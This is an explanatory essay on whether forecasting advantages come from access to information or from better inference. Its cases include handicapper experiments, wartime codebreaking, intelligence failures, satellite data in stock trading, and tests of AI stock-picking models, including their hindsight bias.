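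Slovic showed the handicappers a list of 88 facts found on a horse's past-performance chart, such as the weight it would carry, the jockey's record and the number of days since its last race. Each handicapper picked the 5 facts he would most want if he could have only 5, then did the same for 10, 20 and 40. Slovic then gave them real data from 40 past races, disguised so nobody could recognise the horses. The handicappers predicted the top five finishers in each race four times, with 5, 10, 20 and finally 40 facts about each horse, and said each time how confident they were.

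They picked the winner about 17% of the time, whether they had 5 facts or 40. As the facts accumulated, three became less accurate, two became more accurate and three stayed the same. All eight became more confident. Their average confidence rose from just under 20%, which was about right, to more than 30%.

The extra facts made the handicappers more confident without improving their choices, so their probabilities became less accurate. Someone who gives a 19% chance to picks that win 17% of the time has an expected Brier score of about 0.14. If he gives the same picks a 32% chance, his score worsens to about 0.16.

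Eight people are too few to establish a general law, and the design limited how much the extra facts could help. Each handicapper first chose the five facts he considered most useful, so the later ones were less useful in his own judgement, and much of what they contained probably overlapped with what he already had. For example, a horse's average finishing position and its share of wins both summarise the same record. No one received decisive information, such as a tip from the stable that the favourite was lame. The experiment is a warning about more facts of the same kind, which make up most of an analyst's daily reading, but it has little bearing on a secret that settles the question.

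Heuer argued that more detail about a factor an analyst has already considered should rarely change the analyst's confidence much, whereas learning that the factor works differently from how the analyst supposed can change the whole judgement. He also criticised the idea of intelligence as a mosaic, in which the picture appears once enough pieces are in place. In his experience, analysts usually formed the picture first and then found pieces to fit.

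### Puzzles and mysteries

How much secret information can add depends on whether the answer to the question exists yet. Joseph Nye, who chaired the National Intelligence Council, which writes the US intelligence agencies' joint estimates, drew this distinction in 1994. A spy or a satellite could find out how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but nobody could steal the answer to whether Boris Yeltsin would have Russian inflation under control in a year, because Yeltsin didn't know it either. Gregory Treverton, who later chaired the council, popularized this as the distinction between puzzles, which already have an answer, and mysteries, which don't yet have one.

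Finding a missing fact can move the answer to a puzzle from even odds to near certainty, but no such fact exists for a mystery. If an election is a toss-up given everything anybody could know today, the best possible forecast is 50%, and tapping the candidates' phones won't improve it.

A mystery can become a puzzle, as when a leader who was undecided about going to war gives the order. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, US intelligence called the risk "notable" in early December and later "very high". IFP reports that users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, didn't put the probability above 50% until mid-February. By then the US government had spent weeks publicising its warnings, so the forecasters knew what the agencies had concluded. But sharing a conclusion closes an information gap only if the audience trusts it, and the forecasters couldn't inspect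 the agencies' sources.

The course of the war after the invasion was still largely a mystery. US officials warned that Kyiv could fall within days, but it held. Russia's plans were excellent evidence of what Russia would attempt, but much weaker evidence of how well its army would fight or how hard Ukrainians would resist.

### When access decided battles

Wartime codebreaking shows how valuable access to secret information can be when the question is a puzzle. In the spring of 1942, US Navy codebreakers at Pearl Harbor could read parts of Japan's main naval code. They learned that a large Japanese fleet was about to attack a place code-named AF. They believed AF was Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific, but some colleagues in Washington who had the same messages disagreed.

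To settle the matter, they arranged for the garrison at Midway to radio, unencrypted, that its water-distilling plant had broken down. Soon afterwards the Japanese reported in a message that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz positioned his three aircraft carriers in ambush, and in the battle that followed the Japanese lost four carriers and the Americans one.

A good strategist with no decrypted messages might have listed Midway among several likely targets, but he could not have worked out when the fleet would come, and Nimitz could not have risked all his carriers on a hunch. The codebreakers also needed a great deal of inference to crack the code, guess what AF meant and design a test of the guess, but Nimitz needed only their answer.

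The Battle of the Atlantic comes close to an ablation of secret information, because Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park lost their access for part of it. In the second half of 1941, they were reading messages to and from German submarines, and the navy steered convoys around the submarines. In February 1942, Germany added a fourth rotor to the Enigma cipher machines on its Atlantic submarines, and Bletchley could not read that traffic for about ten months. Allied shipping losses rose steeply that year. The lost access cannot explain the whole rise, since the United States had just entered the war and many ships were sailing along its coast without escorts.

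### Iraq's missing weapons

In 2002, whether Iraq had chemical, biological or nuclear weapons was also a puzzle, since people in Baghdad knew the answer. That October, a National Intelligence Estimate, the most authoritative kind of US intelligence report, judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It put the chemical stockpile at between 100 and 500 tonnes. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

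The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission in 2005 blamed both poor information and poor reasoning. The agencies had few sources of their own inside Iraq after United Nations inspectors left in 1998. Much of the case for mobile biological laboratories came from one defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had made the story up. American analysts could not question him themselves before the war.

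The reasoning errors would have done damage even with better sources. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Centrifuge specialists at the Department of Energy examined the same evidence and thought the tubes were better suited to conventional rockets. They were right, but the estimate's main text adopted the CIA's view.

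Extra data also misled analysts about chemical weapons. The commission found that satellites had begun to photograph suspect sites more often, and that analysts mistook the increase in pictures for an increase in activity. If the analysts had known how the pictures were collected, they could have corrected for this, so the error could be classed as either missing information or poor inference.

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who reviewed the failure for the CIA, concluded that better reasoning alone would have made analysts much less certain, but that they would probably still have thought Iraq had weapons. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, had deceived inspectors and was still behaving as if it had something to hide. As an illustration, lowering the probability from 90% to 60% would have improved the Brier score from 0.81 to 0.36. To get a score close to zero, the agencies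 would have needed a well-placed source in Baghdad whom they believed.

### Betting on a secret

People with such a source can now make money from it on prediction markets. On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. About a week earlier, someone had opened an account on Polymarket, a market where people bet with cryptocurrency. The account's owner bet roughly $33,000, mostly on Maduro losing power by the end of January, and won more than $400,000. That implies the bettor paid about 8 cents for each dollar of winnings, so other traders thought the event was about 8% likely.

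In April 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged a US Army soldier with using classified information to make the bets. They allege he had taken part in planning and carrying out the operation. Two months earlier, Israeli prosecutors had charged an army reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets on Israel's military operations. They say the bets drew on secrets the reservist had learned through his service.

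The traders who gave Maduro's fall an 8% chance may have reasoned well. American warships had been off Venezuela for months, but many such build-ups end without a raid, and the date wasn't public. Someone who knew the operation was coming could have predicted his fall much more confidently without any view about Venezuelan politics.

In principle, the insider's bets should move the price and so inform everyone else, as the café landlord's bets would. But large bets attract attention, and an insider who fears prosecution has good reason to stop betting while the price is still badly wrong.

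## Hedge funds and satellite images: what bought data adds

Investors can also legally buy an information advantage. Hedge funds, which invest for institutions and rich people, subscribe to "alternative data", meaning information about companies from sources other than company reports and market prices, such as card payments, app downloads and satellite photographs. One such product, a count of the cars outside shops, shows how much this kind of advantage is worth and how long it lasts.

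### From photograph to forecast

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count cars to see how his stores were doing. In 2011 RS Metrics began selling investors the same information for thousands of stores. Satellites photograph the car parks between late morning and early afternoon, software counts the cars, and people check the counts. Katona, Painter and colleagues (2025), in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, studied the counts from 2011 to 2017 for 44 large American retailers, covering about 67,000 stores.

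For each retailer, they divided the number of cars by the number of parking spaces and compared this "fill rate" with the same stores' rate a year earlier. At 1,210 Target stores in the third quarter of 2016, for example, an average of about 157,000 cars filled 26.4% of the 595,000 spaces, down from 26.9% the year before.

The measure is rough, because satellites can't see through cloud or into underground car parks, and they covered only 58% of the typical retailer's stores. It still predicted sales. When growth in the fill rate was one standard deviation higher (about 5 percentage points), sales growth at existing stores was about 0.8 points higher, and average sales growth was only 1.3%. Falls in the fill rate were nearly three times as informative as rises.

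The previous quarter's sales growth, which anyone could look up, was about five times as strong a predictor as the car counts. A forecaster in a tournament could therefore do well with that figure alone and would gain little from the satellite images. An investor can't earn much from it, because the share price already reflects it, and makes money instead from the small improvement that the car counts add.

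### Trading on the counts

Katona and colleagues tested a trading strategy. Before each round of quarterly results, an investor buys shares in the 25% of retailers whose fill rates have grown most and sells short the 25% whose fill rates have grown least. Selling short means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. Over the three days around the announcement, the first group beat comparable shares by 1.7% and the second trailed them by 3.1%. The combined gain was 4.8%, or 4.7% after the fee for borrowing shares.

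The profit came from making many bets, each slightly better than a coin toss. The correlation between fill-rate growth and the share price's reaction to results was 0.12. If both followed bell curves, someone who bet on every retailer according to whether its fill-rate growth was above or below average would have been right about 54% of the time.

The data cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, plus processing costs. A fund that put $3 million on each side of the strategy every quarter would have made about $570,000 a year before trading costs. Someone with $30,000 on each side would have made $5,700, far less than the subscription. Counting cars is in principle a form of search, since anyone may do it, but it works as access when only large investors can profit from buying the data.

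### Investors without the data

About five trading days before results, short sellers began borrowing more shares in the retailers whose car parks were emptying. Individual investors were buying the same shares. They couldn't follow the short sellers' lead, because the public sees short-selling figures only twice a month, after a delay.

Katona and colleagues estimated how much of this was due to the satellites by comparing the covered retailers with similar competitors that the satellites did not cover, before and after the data went on sale. Short sellers became better at anticipating bad results at the covered retailers. Individual investors' purchases became a worse guide to results there, even as their trades in the uncovered retailers became a better one. Individuals were now trading against people who knew more about the covered companies, and nothing suggests that their own reasoning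 about those companies had become worse.

Trading in the covered retailers' shares also became more expensive before they reported results. The effective gap between buying and selling prices widened by 19%, as one would expect when dealers fear they are trading with someone better informed. The study doesn't show how much money passed from individuals to short sellers, and RS Metrics chose which retailers to cover, so covered and uncovered retailers may have differed in other ways. The standard method for identifying individuals' trades is also unreliable, and missed 65% of them in one experiment, though the study's result held up under several checks.

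The release of car-park data hurt professional stock-pickers too. *Displaced by Big Data?* (Bonelli and Foucault, 2024) found that it reduced active fund managers' ability to pick winners among the covered shares. The decline was larger for managers who relied on knowing an industry well or being near the companies, and they responded by selling out of the covered shares. Their expertise evidently gave them less of an advantage once other people could buy much of the same information.

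Satellites can also estimate how much crude oil is in storage tanks, but clouds sometimes block the view. Because cloud cover is unrelated to business, it creates a natural experiment on what the images add. Oil prices react more strongly to the US government's inventory figures after cloudy weeks than after clear ones, according to research by Mukherjee, Panayotov and Shon that Katona and colleagues cite. In clear weeks, traders seem to have already learned part of the news from the satellites.

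### Better for next quarter, worse for five years out

Car counts help predict a retailer's sales this quarter but are of little use in predicting whether it will have a good strategy in five years. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2021) argue in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* that most alternative data have this bias towards the near future and can therefore make long-range forecasts worse.

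In their model, an analyst divides her effort between short-term research (s) and long-term research (l). Her cost is

a·s² + b·l² + c·s·l

where the last term means that each task is harder when she is already busy with the other. An extra unit of long-term effort therefore costs her 2b·l + c·s. Alternative data make short-term research cheaper by lowering a, so she does more of it. The rise in s makes long-term research more costly, and she does less.

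Suppose a, b and c all equal 1 and an extra unit of effort on either task is worth 3 to her. She then puts 1 unit into each. If cheap data lower a to 0.75, her short-term effort rises to 1.5 and her long-term effort falls to 0.75.

The analyst's long-term forecast won't necessarily get worse, because knowing more about next year also helps her predict later years. In this example, it gets worse only if less than about 70% of a change in short-term earnings carries over into long-term earnings. Even then, she isn't making a mistake. Blackwell's result that more evidence never hurts a perfect reasoner assumes that using the evidence takes no time or effort, but her attention is limited. She is better off overall, though anyone who relies on her five-year forecast may be worse off.

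To test the theory, Dessaint and colleagues measured how much of the variation in companies' actual earnings was explained by each American analyst's forecasts between 1983 and 2017. The average was about 80% for forecasts less than a year ahead and 31% for those more than four years ahead. As the number of data sellers grew between 1993 and 2017, the short-term figure rose by 11.5 percentage points and the long-term figure fell by 20. Many other things changed over those years, so the trend alone doesn't show that the data were responsible.

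A second test used StockTwits, a social network where investors post about shares. It spread to some companies sooner than others, so some analysts had more of this new material than their colleagues. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the share of earnings variation that analysts explained by about 0.6 points for horizons of up to a year, and lowered it by 1.5 to 1.9 points for horizons beyond two years. The effect was stronger for analysts who covered many companies, as the model predicts for people with less attention to spare. The effect is modest, but it is better evidence of cause than the long-run trend. StockTwits posts are public, so the horizon effect comes from data being easy to use, and it applies to searching for data as well as having access to it.

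### Why prices can't reveal everything

If satellite data help predict results, share prices can't fully absorb that information as soon as anyone trades on it. The economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed why in their 1980 paper *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*. If prices revealed everything the buyers of data knew, everyone else could learn it free by looking at the price, and nobody would pay for the data. But if nobody paid, prices wouldn't contain the information, and someone could profit by buying it.

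This problem is resolved if prices reveal only part of what informed traders know. People also trade shares for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as selling to pay for a house, so other traders can't tell whether a price fell because of bad news or because someone needed cash. This noise lets informed traders earn enough to cover what they paid for their information.

The subscriber's gain shrinks as more traders subscribe, for two reasons. Their combined trades move the price closer to what the data imply, which leaves less mispricing to exploit. There are also fewer uninformed traders for each subscriber to profit from. Traders keep subscribing until the benefit just covers the cost. In Grossman and Stiglitz's worked example, where some traders buy the data and others don't, that point satisfies

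Var(u | price) / Var(u | data) = e^(2ac)

Here u is the share's eventual payoff, c is now the cost of the data, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with that of someone who has the data. If 2ac is 0.1, the variance is about 10.5% higher for the person who sees only the price. Halving the cost of the data attracts more subscribers, which cuts the difference to about 5%.

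The 4.7% return in the car-park study therefore overstates what subscribers kept, because part of it paid for the data and the staff to process them. The theory also suggests why the short sellers could profit without moving prices much beforehand. Their trades were a small part of the total, and other trading hid them.

### How fast the advantage fades

In the car-park study, share prices before results became detectably more informative only about three years after the data first went on sale, as more investors adopted such data. Quartz reported that the trading opportunity still existed after eight years, but expected it to fade as publicity and cheaper satellites attracted competitors. A survey of forty senior employees at investment firms, reported in Institutional Investor's *Big Data Too Popular for its Own Good*, found that average spending on alternative data was about $900,000 a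 year and that the edge from any one source declined as more firms bought it.

The best-known measurement of how trading signals decay comes from signals that needed no bought data. As *Not All Factors Crowd Equally* (2025) recounts, McLean and Pontiff looked at 97 characteristics that academics had found to predict share returns, such as how cheap a share is relative to its company's assets. The returns from trading on them fell by about 58% after publication. McLean and Pontiff attributed up to 26 percentage points of this fall to patterns that had been partly flukes, and the remaining 32 or more to investors who read the research and traded on it.

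Most of those signals came from public records, so whoever found them first had an advantage in inference. Once the signals were published, anyone could use them. We therefore can't tell from the fading of a trading advantage whether it came from better information or better inference. Trading on either kind of advantage exposes it to others, whereas a superforecaster can enter a good forecast in a private survey without revealing anything.

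### Does AI make bought data more valuable?

In a survey of 56 investment firms in September and October 2025, Crisil Coalition Greenwich found that 63% planned to increase their budgets for alternative data, partly because of generative AI. Katona and colleagues note that many analysts and mutual funds had not used satellite data because of its cost and the difficulty of fitting it into their existing work. Language models can do much of the cleaning and coding, which makes a given dataset useful to more firms.

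By Grossman and Stiglitz's logic, however, lower processing costs should also reduce what each firm earns from the data, because more firms will use them. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, add that firms using similar AI systems will tend to make the same trades. In their model, a signal decays at a natural rate plus an extra rate due to AI, and its half-life, the time it takes to lose half its value, is ln 2 divided by the total rate. Assuming that about 70% of the market uses AI, they get a half-life of about 18 months. The model's inputs are assumed, and nobody has yet checked this figure against the track record of a bought dataset.

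AI could also replace some bought data by drawing similar conclusions from public filings, though older evidence suggests limits to this. Katona and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Cao, Jiang and others in which satellite data enabled human analysts to forecast earnings more accurately than an AI algorithm. Today's models reason far better than that one, but they still can't deduce from last quarter's accounts how many people went shopping this week. AI seems most likely to reduce the value of datasets sold mainly for their processing, and to leave more of the value with whoever controls facts that nobody else has recorded.

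### What the law forbids

American law usually allows investors to trade on better information. The main prohibition, in section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act and the accompanying Rule 10b-5, is against fraud. Courts treat insider trading as fraud when the trader breaks a duty of trust, for example when an executive trades on unpublished results.

Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer in New York in the 1970s, tested this rule. He handled takeover documents with the companies' names removed, worked out the names from other details, and bought shares in the targets. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because he owed no duty to the people who sold him the shares. In 1997 the Court closed much of this gap by ruling that a trader can also commit fraud by misusing information someone else entrusted to him. Chiarella's deductions had taken some skill, but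 under the later rule his case would have depended on how he got the documents.

Investors have more legal freedom to trade on what they infer from properly obtained facts. Under the mosaic theory, an analyst may combine public facts with minor private ones and trade on the conclusion, even if it would have been illegal to trade on the same conclusion after hearing it from the company's finance director.

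Companies had been giving favoured analysts and investors early warnings about their earnings. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Regulation Fair Disclosure, which requires a company that deliberately tells such people something important to tell the public at the same time. The rule binds companies and those who speak for them, so it doesn't stop a fund from buying satellite counts of the cars in a company's car park, even though the fund may learn nearly as much from them as from a friendly executive.

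App Annie, which sold estimates of mobile apps' performance, shows what can happen when a data seller has access to secrets. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021), app makers gave the company their confidential figures in return for a free tool that tracked their apps. App Annie promised to use the figures only after pooling them and removing names. It then sold estimates, supposedly from a statistical model, to customers including more than 100 trading firms.

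From 2014 to 2018, staff in Beijing used individual companies' real figures to correct the model's estimates. In 2016 the chief data scientist proposed a better model, but Schmitt, the chief executive, thought it would cost too much for a modest improvement. He approved "error-halving" instead. If the model estimated 1.4 million downloads and the true figure was 1 million, the company would sell an estimate of 1.2 million. The chief data scientist refused to help, saying that only changes to the model should make its estimates more accurate. Customers couldn't tell from the estimates that the improvement came from companies' confidential figures rather than better inference.

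App Annie paid $10 million and Schmitt paid $300,000 in the SEC's first fraud case against a seller of alternative data. Neither admitted or denied the findings. The SEC accused them of lying about where the estimates came from, but did not accuse the trading firms of wrongdoing. In an analysis on JD Supra, the law firm Patterson Belknap warned that funds that knowingly bought such data could face fraud cases themselves. It also noted that one SEC commissioner thought the case had stretched the fraud rule too far. App Annie stopped altering its estimates after learning of the investigation, and eventually adopted the model its chief data scientist had proposed in 2016.

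## AI stock-pickers limited to public records

Investors can try to beat the market using only public company accounts, share prices and economic statistics. Several research teams have limited AI analysts to these records and compared them with professionals. The AI analysts had no information that the professionals couldn't get, so any real lead must come from search or inference. But an apparent lead may not be real, because most of these tests use old data, and the model or its designers may already know what happened next.

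### Thirty years of adjusted portfolios

Ed deHaan, Chanseok Lee and Suzie Noh of Stanford and Miao Liu of Boston College built an AI analyst limited to public records for *The Shadow Price of "Public" Information* (2025). They used it to adjust the portfolios that about 3,300 actively managed American mutual funds held between 1990 and 2020. Managers of such funds choose shares instead of copying an index.

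The model was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts companies into groups using yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company is worth less than $500 million and whether trading in its shares has risen. It then predicts that a company will do as well as past companies in its group did on average. Each tree learns from a different random part of the data, and the forest averages their predictions, which reduces noise just as averaging many people's forecasts does.

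According to Walsh's *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks* (2025), the researchers gave the model 170 variables, ranging from Treasury rates and credit ratings to the tone of companies' earnings calls and regulatory filings, all from public sources that fund managers could easily have used. The researchers first trained the model on data from 1980 to 1990. According to CXO Advisory's *"Hire" an AI Analyst?* (2025), they then retrained it every year on all the data up to that point.

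Once a quarter, the model sorted shares into ten groups by expected performance. It swapped holdings that seemed likely to do badly for similar shares that seemed likely to do better, and moved money from the worst holdings into an index fund. It had to preserve each fund's size and basic features, such as level of risk and number of shares. At the end of the quarter, the researchers reset each fund to its manager's real portfolio and ran the model again. The model changed roughly half of the funds' combined holdings each quarter.

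The managers had beaten their benchmarks by an average of $2.8 million a quarter. The model's changes added another $17.1 million, and its portfolios beat 93% of the managers over their funds' lifetimes. The gains were so large that the researchers spent a year looking for a mistake and found none.

The average fund charged its investors $3.6 million a quarter, so it could have spent nearly five times its fees on better analysis before using up the $17.1 million gain. That gain is the "shadow price" in the study's title. If managers take every profit that is worth the effort, capturing this one would have cost them at least $17.1 million. Otherwise, they were making mistakes they could have fixed for less.

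### Reading more or combining better

The model mostly used simple variables, such as a company's size and the dollar value of trading in its shares, although the researchers had expected it to rely on sophisticated ones. Fund managers already knew these figures or could look them up in seconds, so the model's lead can't have come mainly from finding records that people had missed.

Simple figures can help predict returns in combination even when each is useless alone. Suppose small companies do well when trading in their shares is rising, and large ones do well when it is falling. If small and large companies are equally common, neither size nor trading volume predicts anything by itself, but together they predict a great deal. With 170 variables there are 14,365 pairs and 804,440 groups of three. A manager could look up any figure in the table, but could not check all those combinations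 by hand.

A manager who received the whole table would therefore still be behind without the forest's rules for combining the figures, so the advantage was mostly inference. A fund could have hired enough quantitative analysts to do the same work, so "superhuman" here mostly means much cheaper. In *This Stanford professor built a ‘Terminator’ AI fund manager that crushed 93%* (McKenna, 2025), DeHaan says the model did in hours what might otherwise have taken ten skilled employees.

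Some of the improvement came from moving money out of doubtful shares and into index funds, which reduced most portfolios' risk. When the model could choose a whole portfolio with few restrictions, it put an average of 42% into index funds and performed just as well. Like forecasting the base rate, buying the index is sensible for someone with no good reason to expect a particular share to do better or worse than the rest.

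Some managers may have had reasons other than overconfidence for not putting this much into an index. The fee for an actively managed fund is hard to justify when 42% of the money is in an index. The study allowed for some practical limits on what funds can hold, but comparing returns can't show whether a manager judged poorly or was reluctant to look idle.

### What human analysts added

Share analysts at banks and brokers publish their forecasts, which makes them easier to compare with a machine. *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compares analysts' predictions of share returns with those of an AI analyst trained on company disclosures, industry trends and economic indicators.

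The AI beat 54.5% of the analysts' forecasts, according to Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* Trading on its forecasts instead of theirs earned an extra 0.50 to 0.72 percentage points a month, or roughly 6% to 9% a year. Economic indicators and companies' past share returns accounted for about half of the AI's predictive power. Both are easy to look up, as are the variables that mattered most in the Stanford-led team's model.

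The machine did only about as well as the best analysts, the 7.3% who had done unusually well in each of the previous five years.

Some of the AI's lead over the analysts it beat may have had nothing to do with the quality of their reasoning. Analysts have reasons to publish optimistic forecasts, since their employers may want business from the companies they cover. If an analyst privately expects a share to return 5% but publishes 15%, an AI can beat the published forecast without knowing or understanding anything the analyst doesn't.

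The AI did better than people when information was plentiful and easy to interpret, but worse when a company was in financial distress or depended heavily on intangible assets, such as patents and brands. Knowledge of how an industry or institution works matters more in these cases. For example, a struggling company's survival may depend on whether its bank will renew a loan. Someone who knows how that bank treats its borrowers may be able to guess the answer long before it appears in the accounts.

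Cao and colleagues then added the analysts' own forecasts to the AI's inputs. In *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Impact, 2023), they report that the combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts and did better than the AI alone in most years. It also made far fewer extreme errors.

This is one row of the two-by-two test, with the same kind of model given less evidence and then more. A perfect reasoner who already had the public records would gain nothing from analysts' forecasts if they were just those records plus noise. The machine did gain, so the forecasts contained something it lacked. That could be knowledge missing from the records, or a conclusion that analysts had drawn from them and the machine had not. The analysts' success with distressed companies favours missing knowledge, because those companies' records contain the least information about what matters.

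Katona and colleagues cited this study as evidence that alternative data can put analysts ahead of an AI. However, the analysts caught up only if their employers had also invested in AI, so bought data and the means to process it evidently worked better together for them.

### GPT-4 and the anonymous accounts

Random forests can use only the variables researchers prepare for them, whereas a language model can read a company's accounts more or less as an analyst does. In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2024) gave GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models, financial statements in a standard format with the companies' names removed. They asked it to predict whether each company's earnings would rise or fall.

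CXO Advisory's *AIs for Financial Statement Analysis?* reports that GPT-4's forecasts from financial statements were right 60% of the time, compared with 53% for analysts' forecasts. The statements came from 15,401 companies between 1968 and 2023, but analysts' forecasts were available for only 3,152 of them. GPT-4 also did about as well as a machine-learning model built for the task. Unlike GPT-4, the analysts knew the companies' names and could read news about them, so this looked like an unusually clear case of better inference from less information.

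Nikolaev withdrew the paper behind this result in February 2025, and a policy brief based on it by Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev is now marked as temporarily withdrawn for revision at the author's request. In October 2025 Nikolaev also withdrew a companion paper on ChatGPT's summaries of company reports, *Bloated Disclosures* (Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev, 2023), because a co-author had tried and failed to replicate its key results, but that explanation applies only to the companion paper.

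Levy, an accounting researcher at the University of Chicago, raised separate objections to this line of research in *Caution Ahead*. He found that the language models of the time reasoned poorly with numbers, which made it odd that they were so good at analysing accounts. He also found that commercial models had been trained on information from after the dates of the decisions they were supposed to be making, and that this could explain a considerable share of their apparent skill.

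### When the model remembers the future

Researchers test trading methods by running them on past data, which is called backtesting. If a language model has read the news up to 2023, asking it which shares to buy in 2019 isn't a fair test of forecasting, because it may remember which ones went up. If it does, its answers will look like excellent inference but will come from an information advantage that no investor could have had in 2019.

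Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, measured how much a model's memory of past events can inflate its backtest returns. They searched for a prompt that makes a model draw on this memory, then reduced the memory's influence on its trading decisions. In tests on five small models and the shares of five very large companies, this cut one model's average backtest return by 67%. For the three larger models, returns in 2025, after their training data ended, barely changed, so the method had mainly removed hindsight and left whatever real skill the models had. Small models trading famous shares are not typical of the field, and other cases may be less severe.

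A more thorough remedy is to train a model only on text written before a given date. *DatedGPT* (2026) does this for a series of cutoff years. It confirms that each model gets worse at predicting text as the text gets later than its cutoff, as expected if the model was trained on nothing later. The study then takes models that were trained on later text and splits their trading signals into a part that a properly dated model could reproduce and a remainder. In several models the remainder also predicted returns, which is a sign of hindsight. The drawback of dated models is that they are trained on less text, and usually with much less computing power, so they reason less well than the best current models.

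Kim and colleagues relied on hiding the companies' identities to keep the model from using hindsight. That works only if the model can't identify a company from its figures, and it also removes useful facts. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) gives the example of a company planning to lay off 10,000 employees. The layoffs would be drastic for a company with 12,000 employees but modest for one with a million, and a reader who doesn't know the company may not be able to tell which it is. A model that does worse on anonymous text may therefore have lost its hindsight or some legitimate background knowledge.

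Another safeguard is to test the model only on events after its training data ended. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 headlines from after that point and asked whether they were good or bad for a company's shares. Portfolios based on its answers matched the market's first reaction on about 90% of days. Nobody could have profited from this, because prices reacted before anyone could trade. But GPT-4's answers also predicted how prices drifted afterwards, especially for small companies and bad news, and larger models generally did better than smaller ones. Everyone could read the same headlines, so this is better evidence of inference than the withdrawn study, although larger models also remember more background facts.

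Since April 2025, Chen and Pu (2026) have had a language model rate about 1,000 large American companies every trading day. Running the test live rules out hindsight, because future prices aren't yet known. But the model gathers its own information for each rating, so if it does well, its ratings alone can't show whether it found more information or reasoned better.

### When the designers remember it

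The Stanford-led team and Cao and colleagues used conventional machine-learning models, which start with no knowledge of the world. Training such a model only on data from before each prediction prevents it from learning what happened later. But its designers know what happened, and that knowledge can influence which variables and method they choose. A researcher in 2025 has read decades of work on what predicted share returns after 1990, and some of those patterns were flukes. Random forests in their modern form date from 2001, so for the first third of the period, the AI analyst used a technique that no manager had yet. This inference advantage partly excuses the managers' failure to match the model.

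Outcomes can also leak through a programming error. In 2023, DeMiguel, Gil-Bazo, Nogales and Santos reported in the *Journal of Financial Economics* that machine learning could select mutual funds that beat their benchmarks by 2.4% a year after costs. IFA, an investment adviser, attributes the result to a one-character coding error that gave the model access to the next month's returns. Other researchers repeated the analysis and overturned the finding, as Swedroe recounts in *Machine Learning Can’t Pick Winning Funds*. Peer review had not caught the error, and until someone checks the code, a model with access to future returns will appear to reason very well.

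Short tests can also make a trading method look better than it is. Money.ca describes 2026 research in which most AI trading strategies failed to beat buying and holding shares once the tests covered more companies and longer periods. Some earlier tests had used as few as three companies' shares over three months. Someone who tests enough strategies on a handful of companies already known to have done well will find a winning strategy, even if none is better than chance.

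### If everyone hired the same analyst

The Stanford-led study estimates what one fund could have gained if every other investor had behaved as they actually did. Noh told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the same tool. Suppose public records justify a price of $110 for a share that trades at $100. A single fund that buys a few shares gains 10%. If a hundred funds run the same model, their orders might push the price to $108, and anyone who buys at that price gains less than 2%. The gain stops shrinking when it only just covers the cost of the analysis, as Grossman and Stiglitz showed for purchased data.

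The $17.1 million also can't be multiplied by the number of funds. If 1,000 funds had each earned that much more than the market in a quarter, other investors would have had to earn $17.1 billion less than the market. The part of the improvement that came from lower risk could remain even if many funds used the same method, because any number of people can hold an index fund without making one another worse off.

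Lopez-Lira and Tang found that returns from their strategy of trading on news headlines fell as more investors adopted language models. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* summarises a study with a longer record, covering American hedge funds from 2005 to 2024. Before 2017, funds that said they used AI to generate trading signals beat the others by about 0.5 percentage points a month. Since then, the difference has been indistinguishable from zero. Competition could explain the change, but so could weaker funds calling themselves AI-driven once the label helped to attract money. Hedge funds also buy data, so the early lead of those using AI can't be credited to inference alone.

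### Profits reported in 2026

In 2026, companies that sell AI forecasts began to report large trading profits. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander relays reports from two founders he met. One said that his company's AI, Preseen, had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. The other founder's company, FutureSearch, said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a market-neutral portfolio, which balances bets on rising and falling shares so that a general rise in prices doesn't help. FutureSearch reported similar margins on Kalshi and Polymarket.

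Alexander believes the founders, but the figures come from them and they have something to sell. He notes that the stock-market result could be luck. The significance of a 25% lead depends on how long it took and how much risk the company ran. The Kalshi result is harder to explain by chance. A bettor who gets only fair odds has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever turning $35 into $2 million, whatever betting strategy he uses. With enough bettors, some would succeed by luck, and those are the ones people would hear about, but very few of them would also happen to run an AI forecasting company.

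If the profits are real, the AIs found prices that were wrong, but the profits alone don't show how they found them. Alexander's main explanation is speed and diligence. A person might need several hours to find a badly priced market and work out what to bet, and could then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrected. An AI can do this in hundreds of markets a week. When Alexander asked FutureSearch's system about the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040, it produced an answer citing 212 sources in five minutes, for $8. Much of this work is search, which can be profitable without better reasoning.

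Preseen's founder told Alexander that he couldn't repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi and others with similar AIs were competing for the rest. This would be expected if the advantage came from searching neglected markets, but small markets would also limit a bettor who simply reasoned better.

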